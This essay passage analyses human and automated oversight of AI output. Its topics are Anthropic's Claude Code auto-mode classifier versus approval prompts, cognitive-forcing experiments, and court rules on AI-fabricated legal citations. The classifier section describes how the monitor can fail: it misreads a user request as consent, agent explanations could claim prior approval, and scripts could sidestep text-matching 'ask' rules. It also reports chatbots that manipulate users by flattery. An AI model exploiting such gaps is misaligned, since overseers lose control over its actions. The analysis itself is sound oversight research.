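In the formula for escaped errors, the occurrence rate is 100% if answering the prompt counts as the check. If the check is reading the command, the experiment can't separate how often testers made the check from how often it revealed the danger. Perhaps everyone read the command and 13.6% saw the danger, or perhaps a fifth of the testers read it and two thirds of those saw the danger, which gives nearly the same result. The first case would call for clearer prompts, and the second for a way to get people to read the command.

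### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command needed approval from both, they would together have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is one more command caught in about 175 sessions, even though every session contained a dangerous one, but users would also have to answer all the other prompts.

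If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, the two together would have done slightly better. The testers stopped 13.6% of commands overall. At that rate they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped only 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Suppose the classifier blocks first and the user can overrule it. If users approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved theirs, only the 137 commands in the top left cell would stay blocked, and the catch rate would drop to 13%. Claude Code lets users approve a blocked action afterwards from a list of recent blocks. Users would presumably be more careful with a command the software has just blocked, but how much more is uncertain.

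An independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that the concern is real. It asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model let routine actions through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked only 53.9% of the seven. Some of their approvals probably reflected what they wanted, since 84% of the group were happy for the assistant to call the airport.

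Any of three differences between the studies could explain the large gap between 59.6% and 13.6%, so 13.6% isn't a general figure for human attention. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands. More than a third of the items they saw were problems, compared with a single prompt in the coding sessions. They also needed only about 11 minutes for the whole study.

### Limits of the comparison

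Anthropic commissioned the experiment and sells the product, and the result favours a default that makes long unattended tasks practical. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company also doesn't explain who chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the categories the classifier is instructed to block, the test was easier for it than real work would be.

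The testers weren't working on their own code either, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project. They also knew less than a real developer about what the agent was supposed to do, which is something the classifier judges poorly too. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions inside the company, and it let 17% through. (With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.) In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated that request as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

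The developer who typed that request knows what she meant. If she caught 60% of the commands the classifier missed, roughly the rate Yan's participants achieved, the combined catch rate in the experiment would rise from 89.6% to 95.6%.

False alarms matter as well, as they did for Gurram's monitor. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, but the March account includes one for the classifier, which works in two stages:

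1. A fast first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.
2. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. It also released some dangerous ones, so the share of missed actions among the 52 rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could get an action allowed just by writing "the user already approved this".

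A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another way. But false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with the March false-alarm rate and the August catch rate would block about 40 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones. A user who reviewed these blocks might therefore get used to overruling the classifier.

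Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, so manual approval would look worse than it is if cautious users kept it for risky work.

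The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation is unsafe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still misses 11%, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This would also limit the damage from the 110 commands that nobody stopped.

### Fewer and larger checkpoints

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to argue that asking for approval of more actions can make an agent less safe. This result comes from a calculation rather than a study of people, but the drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with it. The 17% also suggests a limit to the approach, because even a fresh reviewer shown the same kind of prompt misses most dangerous commands.

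Participants in Yan's third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

Approval prompts probably have to change in content as well as number, and one option is to have developers approve a plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A plan can reveal both problems before the agent changes anything. Only 34% named risky or destructive commands, and a plan is less useful for catching these. For example, a plan to "remove old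 build files and recompile" sounds fine even in the project where `make clean` deletes the source code.

Another way is to keep the human checkpoint only for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A user can enforce this with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code request approval for specific commands, such as every `git push`, even when the classifier handles everything else. The rule matches the text of the command, so a script that runs the push internally would presumably not trigger it.

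This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless people check a rare prompt about a live database much more carefully than the fortieth prompt of the day in a test project. They may well do so, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Clearer wording could also make prompts easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make clear whether a user can reverse an action, and "deletes 4,000 customer records, no backup" is easier to assess than a line of database code.

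### Planted test items

A company that keeps such a checkpoint can measure it with the method Anthropic used. Airports have long used a similar method. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger describe software that occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb or another threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports use it to monitor and improve how well security officers detect threats. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

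Planted images can show when attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study that used them and found that detection fell after ten minutes under high workload. EU rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a stretch for this reason, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

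In a coding agent, the harness would occasionally ask the developer to approve a dangerous command that it would never run, record the answer, and then reveal that the prompt was a test. Refusing is correct whether the command is real or planted, so developers gain nothing by guessing which it is.

The tests have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the airport system. Similarly, developers would catch a command to erase the whole disk in the middle of a task about fonts more easily than a plausible mistake, so the measured catch rate would be too high. The company also needs many tests before it can judge one person. A developer who catches half of all dangerous commands has about a one-in-six chance of catching three or fewer out of ten, so it would be fairer to report results for a whole team.

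Each planted command is also one more prompt, so for developers who already answer a hundred a day, these tests would add to the fatigue they are supposed to measure. They fit better where the classifier handles routine actions and only a few prompts remain. Planted commands might also keep developers alert by making dangerous commands less rare, but Anthropic's experiment can't show whether they do because each tester saw only one planted command. A company could find out by giving half its developers planted commands, with feedback, for a few weeks and then testing both halves on new ones.

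## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI output

An approval prompt needs only a yes or a no, and most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers said yes to a dangerous command. With cognitive forcing, the interface holds back the AI's output, or the button that accepts it, until the user has made their own decision, waited for a while or answered a question. Doctors use related methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, to interrupt hasty judgments. Software can make users complete these steps without getting them to think, so experiments are needed to find out whether people catch more errors as a result.

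### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the method to AI-assisted decisions. They showed online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead.

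The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom worked with two designs, one after the other. One design had no AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the expected reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. (One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain.) The remaining three used cognitive forcing:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
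- Update: the participant first chose a swap without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change the choice.
- Wait: a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Later papers sometimes misdescribe these designs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), for example, write that users had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs required that. The "on demand" design is also hardly a forcing function in Norman's sense, because participants could finish the task without clicking the button.

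The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.)

| | No AI | AI with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
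| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately did no better than if they had picked an ingredient from the list at random. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, from 64% to 48%, but the drop from 30% to 26% for the whole swap was not significant. People without AI still did much better on these questions than people with any of the forcing designs.

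The "update" group makes this last result look worse. Its members made their first choice under the same conditions as the people without AI, who were right about half the time. If the group ended up near the forcing average of 27%, many of its members must have chosen the right ingredient first and then switched to the AI's.

The formula for escaped errors assumes that people fix every error they find, and here they often didn't. With forcing, participants rejected about half of the AI's wrong ingredients, but in about half of those cases they chose another wrong one.

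Forcing also made no difference to the score over all questions, 57% against 56%. Participants did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have lost most of that gain when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient 72% of the time with the plain explanation and 67% with forcing. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, these figures imply that forcing helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. A payments department would set the threshold far lower, because paying a fraudster costs much more than querying a correct account number.

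The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited, because more than 55% of the ingredients these people chose weren't on the plate. This is normal in online experiments, but a company can't exclude employees who click through its forms.

### Who benefits and who objects

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median.

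| Change from plain explanation to forcing, when the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% to 57% | 50% to 37% (not significant) |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% to 29% | 9% to 26% |
| Got the whole swap right | 2% to 11% | 3% to 6% (not significant) |

They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think. The second row only weakly supports this, since both halves improved by nearly the same amount. They also tested each half separately, but finding a significant result in one and not the other doesn't prove that the halves differ. The gap is clearest for the whole swap, which was the harder task. People with a low need for cognition made more mistakes of their own on that task, and forcing them to think doesn't give them knowledge about food.

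The participants also rated each design on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these two differences could be due to chance. The trade-off that the paper emphasises comes mostly from correlations: the less people liked and trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. Doing well may partly have caused the low ratings, because the participants gave their ratings after finishing the questions, and those who had noticed the AI's mistakes had good reason to trust it less.

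Among people with a high need for cognition, trust fell significantly from 3.89 to 3.56 and liking from 3.75 to 3.44, even though this group probably gained the most from forcing. The other half rated both kinds of design about equally.

People's dislike of this friction becomes a problem when they can choose their tools. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in medicine or law may put up with it, while users of consumer products typically abandon a system that demands thought. Employees who have to use a system can still look for a workaround. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

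Buçinca and colleagues would therefore use the strongest designs only in the few cases where software, given the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation, predicts a clear benefit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* pursues this idea and treats need for cognition as particularly relevant. In the supplier example, the payments system might interrupt the clerk only when an account number changes shortly before a large invoice is due. This works only if the software can pick out risky cases, which Gurram's monitor for AI agents couldn't do.

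### The cost of checking

Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance with a theory that divides thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People normally use the fast kind, and forcing is meant to interrupt it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a less pessimistic account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Someone with an AI suggestion can do the task alone, verify the suggestion or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people verify only if the result matters enough to them or checking is easy enough.

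This would explain why explanations had so often failed to reduce overreliance. Earlier experiments had mostly used tasks where checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's answer about a text, a person may have to read the whole text, and by then they could answer the question themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI.

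- In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced overreliance.
- The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow.
- Overreliance fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.
- When the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to people, they found higher values for harder mazes and for clearer explanations.

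On this account, forcing works by reducing the time and effort people save when they accept output without checking it. A compulsory 30-second wait, for instance, removes most of the time saved. A designer can also make checking easier, which people are unlikely to resent. If the clerk has to log in to the register, search for the supplier and find the right page, she has a strong incentive to rely on the "verified" note instead. Displaying the register entry beside the new account number in the payments system lets her compare them in a few seconds.

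*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether partial explanations reduce overreliance on AI suggestions. In one task, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations were meant to force users to work out the rest. They reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who summarise the results in a later paper, say they worked less well than showing the complete solution. A complete path is probably easy to check, because the user only has to add up the distances.

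The payment result also affects how we should interpret the other experiments. Buçinca and colleagues gave a bonus to the best performer in each batch, so their participants had a reason to make an effort. An employee usually gets nothing extra for catching an AI error, and may fall behind on other work.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Office workers more often have to judge a long draft than make a small decision with a right answer, such as choosing an ingredient. Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on this kind of work with 214 people, who each completed five writing tasks in a session of about an hour. The texts they had to judge included an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a summary of a news article.

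For each task, a button produced an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. All participants saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The draft followed the plan, so it repeated the error. A task went like this:

1. The participant read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use.
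2. The interface presented the forcing questions, if the participant's group had any.
3. The participant rated the output again and wrote feedback on it.
4. The researchers compared the feedback with the planted error. If a participant had accepted a faulty draft, they counted this as overreliance.

The first group (45 people) picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer or write their own. The second group (50 people) named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group (59 people) had both sets of questions, and the control group (60 people) just clicked "Proceed".

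Overreliance was lowest in the group given the questions about assumptions and highest in the group given the "what if" questions. This was the only significant difference in overreliance (p = 0.008 after correcting for multiple comparisons). No forcing group differed significantly from the control group.

In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The corrected tests show that these questions did better than another set of questions. They don't establish that the questions reduced overreliance compared with no questions at all, which is how a reader would naturally take the claim. The group that got the "what if" questions accepted more faulty drafts than the people who only clicked "Proceed", so those questions might even have done harm, but this difference could be chance too. With about 50 people per group,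 the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, is harder to interpret because two of its results, as printed, run opposite to the raw data. The group asked about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (p = 0.002, uncorrected), although it had the highest raw accuracy. Accuracy was also higher on tasks with planted errors, where the raw scores were lower. Both reversals would make sense if the model was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate feedback, in which case the analysis would favour the questions about assumptions over the control. But the paper states that the group asked about assumptions differed significantly only from the "what if" group in the adjusted comparisons, so it seems safest not to rely on this analysis in either direction.

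Participants who answered the questions about assumptions revised their first rating more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after the same kind of adjustment. The measure counts any change, so it also includes people who became more satisfied with a faulty draft.

User preferences were a poor guide here as well. According to the abstract, participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but in the detailed results they rated the combination of both sets highest, and the two single sets didn't differ significantly. The combination did not do significantly better than any other group on overreliance or accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each single set, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred the "what if" questions.

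### Biased advice and persuasive chatbots

Forcing people to think before accepting AI output seems to help less when they have no source that could expose the error. In one experiment (Vejandla and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026), 373 people received advice from a biased AI while making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

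One likely reason is that bias is a pattern across many cases. The advice to call the police may look reasonable for each patient, and thinking harder about one patient doesn't reveal that the AI gives that advice more often for some groups than for others.

Changing the advice itself may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged information about the case instead of making a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. The recommendations influenced the clinicians despite their training,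 so we can't assume that professionals are immune to overreliance.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a warning alone with a warning that users had to answer. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate AI model monitored the conversation for such attempts. The control group followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. When the monitor displayed a warning as soon as it detected an attempt, this fell to 53.7%, a significant drop. When users also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

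The experiment therefore provides no evidence that requiring a response helped, and the interruption may have distracted people from the warning's content. With about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that the response made things worse. Still, the result goes against the ranking in AHRQ's guide, which puts forcing functions well above warnings. That ranking makes sense for a gate that physically prevents an error, but a user can get past a compulsory text box by typing something into it.

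These experiments are also short and artificial. The meal study took 15 minutes on average, and no participant had to live with a bad swap or send out a faulty summary. If the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study reflects approval fatigue, people may well start answering forcing questions by routine too.

### What a forced answer can show

Suppose the company from the earlier example adds a forcing step before the clerk can save a new account number. The system's log will show that she completed it, but how much this proves about the register depends on what the step requires.

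| The clerk has to | The log proves that | She could do this without the register by |
|---|---|---|
| wait 30 seconds | 30 seconds passed | reading her email |
| decide whether the change is right before seeing the AI's view | she chose an answer | guessing "yes" |
| state what the AI has assumed | she entered some text | typing "that the email is genuine" |
| type the account number from the register | she had a number from somewhere | copying it from the email |

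None of the first three steps asks for an answer that can be found only in the register. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately used questions like these in their experiment, with no right or wrong answers, to encourage reflection. This makes sense when the task is to judge a plan, but the software can't distinguish a thoughtful answer from a careless one. The clerk could also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer.

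A question can still lead someone to the source. Seven of the 12 interviewees looked at the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft, but participants often went back to it when the forcing questions appeared. One participant had skimmed the draft without knowing how to check it, then noticed that a step of the plan relied on information missing from the source. However, a researcher was watching the participants and had asked them to think aloud, which probably made them more careful. Someone reading only their answers couldn't have told who had returned to the source.

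The last step in the table is different because the software can compare the clerk's number with the register. The comparison catches a fraudulent number that she copied from the email. If the email is genuine, though, a copied number passes, and someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that she looked it up. The company could instead ask for a detail that appears only in the register, such as the date of the entry's last change. A multiple-choice question is weaker because a clerk who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, although she would guess three such questions in a row correctly less than 2% of the time.

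Requiring this kind of proof conflicts with the advice to make checking easy. If the system displays the register entry beside the new number, the clerk can compare them in seconds, but her click on "Approve" doesn't show that she did. If she has to find the entry and copy a detail from it, the log contains better evidence that she opened the register. But each change takes longer, which gives her more reason to look for a workaround.

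## Lawyers' signatures and court rules on AI-generated citations

A brief filed in a US court supports its arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a lawyer has to sign it. The signature is a human checkpoint enforced by penalties, because a judge can punish a lawyer who signs a brief that cites invented cases. Participants in the experiments described so far, by contrast, risked little by accepting a wrong output. Citations are also unusually easy to check. "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 in a series of published federal decisions, and anyone who looks there can see whether the cited case exists.

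### What the signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a federal trial court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention reading cases, but an appeals court has interpreted it to include that duty. Judge Failla followed that court in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), so lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, which confirms that they exist.

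Newer rules are more explicit. Under a rule in force since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a paper for a Florida court promises that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, added this promise to an older one that there are good grounds for the paper. The older promise covers only what the signer knows and believes, whereas even an honest mistake makes the new one false.

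The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) offers judges a model rule for papers prepared with AI. Under that rule, anyone who signs a paper certifies both that they reviewed it carefully and that it contains nothing fabricated.

These rules add little to a lawyer's duties, but they make a breach easier to prove. Judge Failla had to find bad faith before she could punish a lawyer on her own initiative under Rule 11. Florida's rule, as worded, lets a court punish the signer after only showing that a cited case doesn't exist and giving the signer a hearing.

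None of these signatures forces a check, because a lawyer can sign a brief without reading the cases.

### Bans, disclosure and certification in New York

Individual judges in New York set their own rules on AI. The National Law Review sorts those of the state trial judges in Manhattan into three groups:

- Bans: one court forbids AI during virtual hearings, even for taking notes. This doesn't affect how lawyers write briefs, although the New York judge Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, notes that a few courts do bar lawyers and litigants from using generative AI.
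- Disclosure: lawyers must say whether they used AI, which tool they used and which parts of the paper it wrote.
- Certification: lawyers must affirm either that they used no AI or that they reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and approved it. This is the most common type.

Bans and disclosure rules are hard to enforce. According to Lebovits, a skilled user can edit out the signs of AI writing, and detection software is notoriously inaccurate. He considers draft histories, file metadata and prompt logs better evidence, but judges rarely see them. Disclosure also doesn't make anyone check a citation, though it may help a judge decide where to look.

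A court rule can exempt the riskiest step. Federal judge Broderick in New York requires disclosure and certification and threatens sanctions for omitting them. But the law firm Ropes & Gray reports that lawyers don't have to certify anything if they use AI for research, which is when a tool is likely to supply an invented case.

Under a New York state court policy in force since 1 June 2026, courts should neither prohibit lawyers from using AI to prepare papers nor make them disclose it, because the same duties apply to every paper whether or not AI was used. Judges may still adopt their own rule, and the policy encourages them to use the model rule. Florida went further and forbade its courts to impose any local AI disclosure or certification requirements.

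### The rule that the Fifth Circuit rejected

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule in late 2023. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, lawyers would have ticked a box on a form accompanying each brief to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy and approved it.

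The court received 13 comments. Many said the rule was unnecessary because existing rules already require accuracy, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) later recounted in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) also reports a concern that the rule could discourage lawyers from using AI in beneficial ways. A commentary in Texas Lawbook warned of side disputes about the certificate itself ("satellite litigation"). In *Proposed Change to L.R. 32.3 and Form 6*, the solo practitioner Elefant (2023) objected to singling out generative AI.

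The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. The Fifth Circuit's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* instead reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. (The reminder seems to contain a citation error of its own. It refers to appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B), whereas Elrod gives the number as 46(b)(1)(B).)

The objection that these rules duplicate existing duties is correct for lawyers. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" that Florida had to put such a promise in writing. But people who represent themselves may never have heard of Rule 11. In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, judges say their orders can teach both groups about the risks, while scholars fear that the orders create another barrier for people without a lawyer.

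The ambiguity objection has become stronger because ordinary legal research services now include AI. A lawyer who searches Westlaw or Lexis may not know which box to tick. The results from these services also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research tools. Florida avoids the ambiguity by requiring the same promise for every filing, whatever tools the signer used. This also answers Elefant and weakens the worry about deterring AI use, since a lawyer can't avoid making the promise by not using AI.

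Certifying adds little work for lawyers who already do what Rule 11 requires, because only the paperwork is new. A court can also require certification only from lawyers who have already failed to comply. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, required one firm it had sanctioned to provide certifications for two years.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Judge Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The case doesn't prove that the court should have adopted the rule, because Hersh signed the brief without verifying it and might just as easily have ticked a box to certify that she had.

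### Flycatcher: three rounds of AI review

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, which the toy maker Flycatcher had sued over its trademarks. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking Judge Failla to dismiss the case. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, reported that at least 13 of the cited cases didn't exist and that eight real ones didn't contain the words quoted from them. The final count was 14 invented cases out of 60.

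Failla questioned Feldman under oath. Feldman said he had found cases through Google, Google Scholar and vLex, a research service with AI features. He then reviewed the brief with AI three times, by running some of the arguments through vLex, using a citation checker called Paxton AI, and running the brief through AI once more. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he didn't have the time. He admitted he hadn't fully checked the citations before filing.

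Feldman suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them. She wrote that even on his own account, he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read. The claim that there were three rounds of AI review therefore depends on Feldman's account, and the opinion doesn't establish what the programs compared the citations with. If the reviews did take place, they missed or introduced errors that a person with access to the published decisions could have found by looking up each case.

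The threat of punishment didn't change his habits. When Failla ordered him to explain the brief, his response included a quotation that he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case about fake citations, but the words came from an article on a law firm's website. Failla replied that he had to know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.", at 908 F.3d 49, a page that belongs to a criminal appeal.

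Feldman claimed he had put every case from this last brief in a spreadsheet and downloaded it from the courts' online records. He said he already had a copy of Himmelstein and checked only the citation. To prove that the cited case existed, he sent a screenshot of search results showing a case with a similar name, but that case had a different citation and concerned a different law. The correct decision was the first result in the screenshot.

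Judge Failla found that Feldman either knew his citations were false or had deliberately avoided finding out. She struck the brief and entered default judgment against his client, Affable, which lost without a ruling on its arguments. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

Paying whoever finds errors gives lawyers a reason to check other parties' citations, which they are well placed to do. But this doesn't always work. The National Law Review describes a Mississippi case in which both sides' filings contained invented citations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that two federal judges issued rulings with errors after failing to verify AI output.

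### JMOR: the wrong draft

In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, the lawyer Barry Leff asked a Florida appeals court to review a lower court's order, and his petition cited a nonexistent decision by that same appeals court. Leff explained that he normally has AI do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and removed all the fake citations, but had opened the wrong version during his final edits and ended up filing the AI's first draft.

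In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal referred a lawyer to the state bar for possible discipline because he had failed to verify the citations in his filing. The lawyer said he had filed the wrong draft. The court didn't decide whether this was true, but said it would not excuse his failure to check the draft he filed.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, sees this as a failure of version control. He wants each approval tied to a specific version of a document. A hash, the short fingerprint that also identifies data in tool receipts, could do this:

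1. The lawyer turns the draft into the PDF that she intends to file and compares each citation with its source.
2. She approves the PDF, and the software stores its hash with her name and the time.
3. When someone uploads a PDF to the court, the filing software computes its hash.
4. If the hash differs from the approved one, the software refuses the upload.

On Leff's account, this would have stopped the filing, because the AI's draft and the draft he had checked would have had different hashes. But if he had approved the file only after his final edits, he would have approved the wrong draft and the hashes would have matched.

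If the lawyer approves the file before the final edits, correcting even a comma changes the hash, and she has to approve the file again. If this happens several times per brief, she will probably start to approve without looking. A better tool would also store a list of the citations she has checked and compare it with those in the final file. After a corrected comma, the list would still match, so a quick approval would be enough. The AI's first draft would contain a case that wasn't on the list, and the software could display it.

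Such a record would also help an honest lawyer. Leff could offer the court only his word and a document he said was the right version. A time-stamped hash of that document, made before the filing and kept where he couldn't alter it, would have shown that the document existed by then, though not that he had checked it.

A hash can't fix flaws in the approved document. According to the court, even the petition Leff meant to file left out the decisions against him, which had settled the question since at least 1979. Deleting a fake citation can also leave a false claim behind. Vaquill describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which the judge called it a coverup when lawyers removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported.

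### Several signatures and one check

Lawyers can co-sign a brief without checking it. In a Kansas case, a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. According to Straight Arrow News, one of them had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three had signed without checking.

In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that two lawyers had breached their duties by presenting false citations that neither had checked. It fined only the lawyer who drafted the filing. This seems fair, but it means the co-signer was not fined for signing without checking the citations.

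The EU's two-person rule has the same weakness. A law firm could have someone who didn't write the brief check the citations, and record who opened which decision. A co-signer could then at least see which decisions nobody had opened.

### Do the penalties deter?

Failla's default judgment was unusual. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in a public database of AI hallucination cases. Only 158 of them included a sum of more than $1, and the median of those sums, which include fee awards as well as fines, was $3,000.

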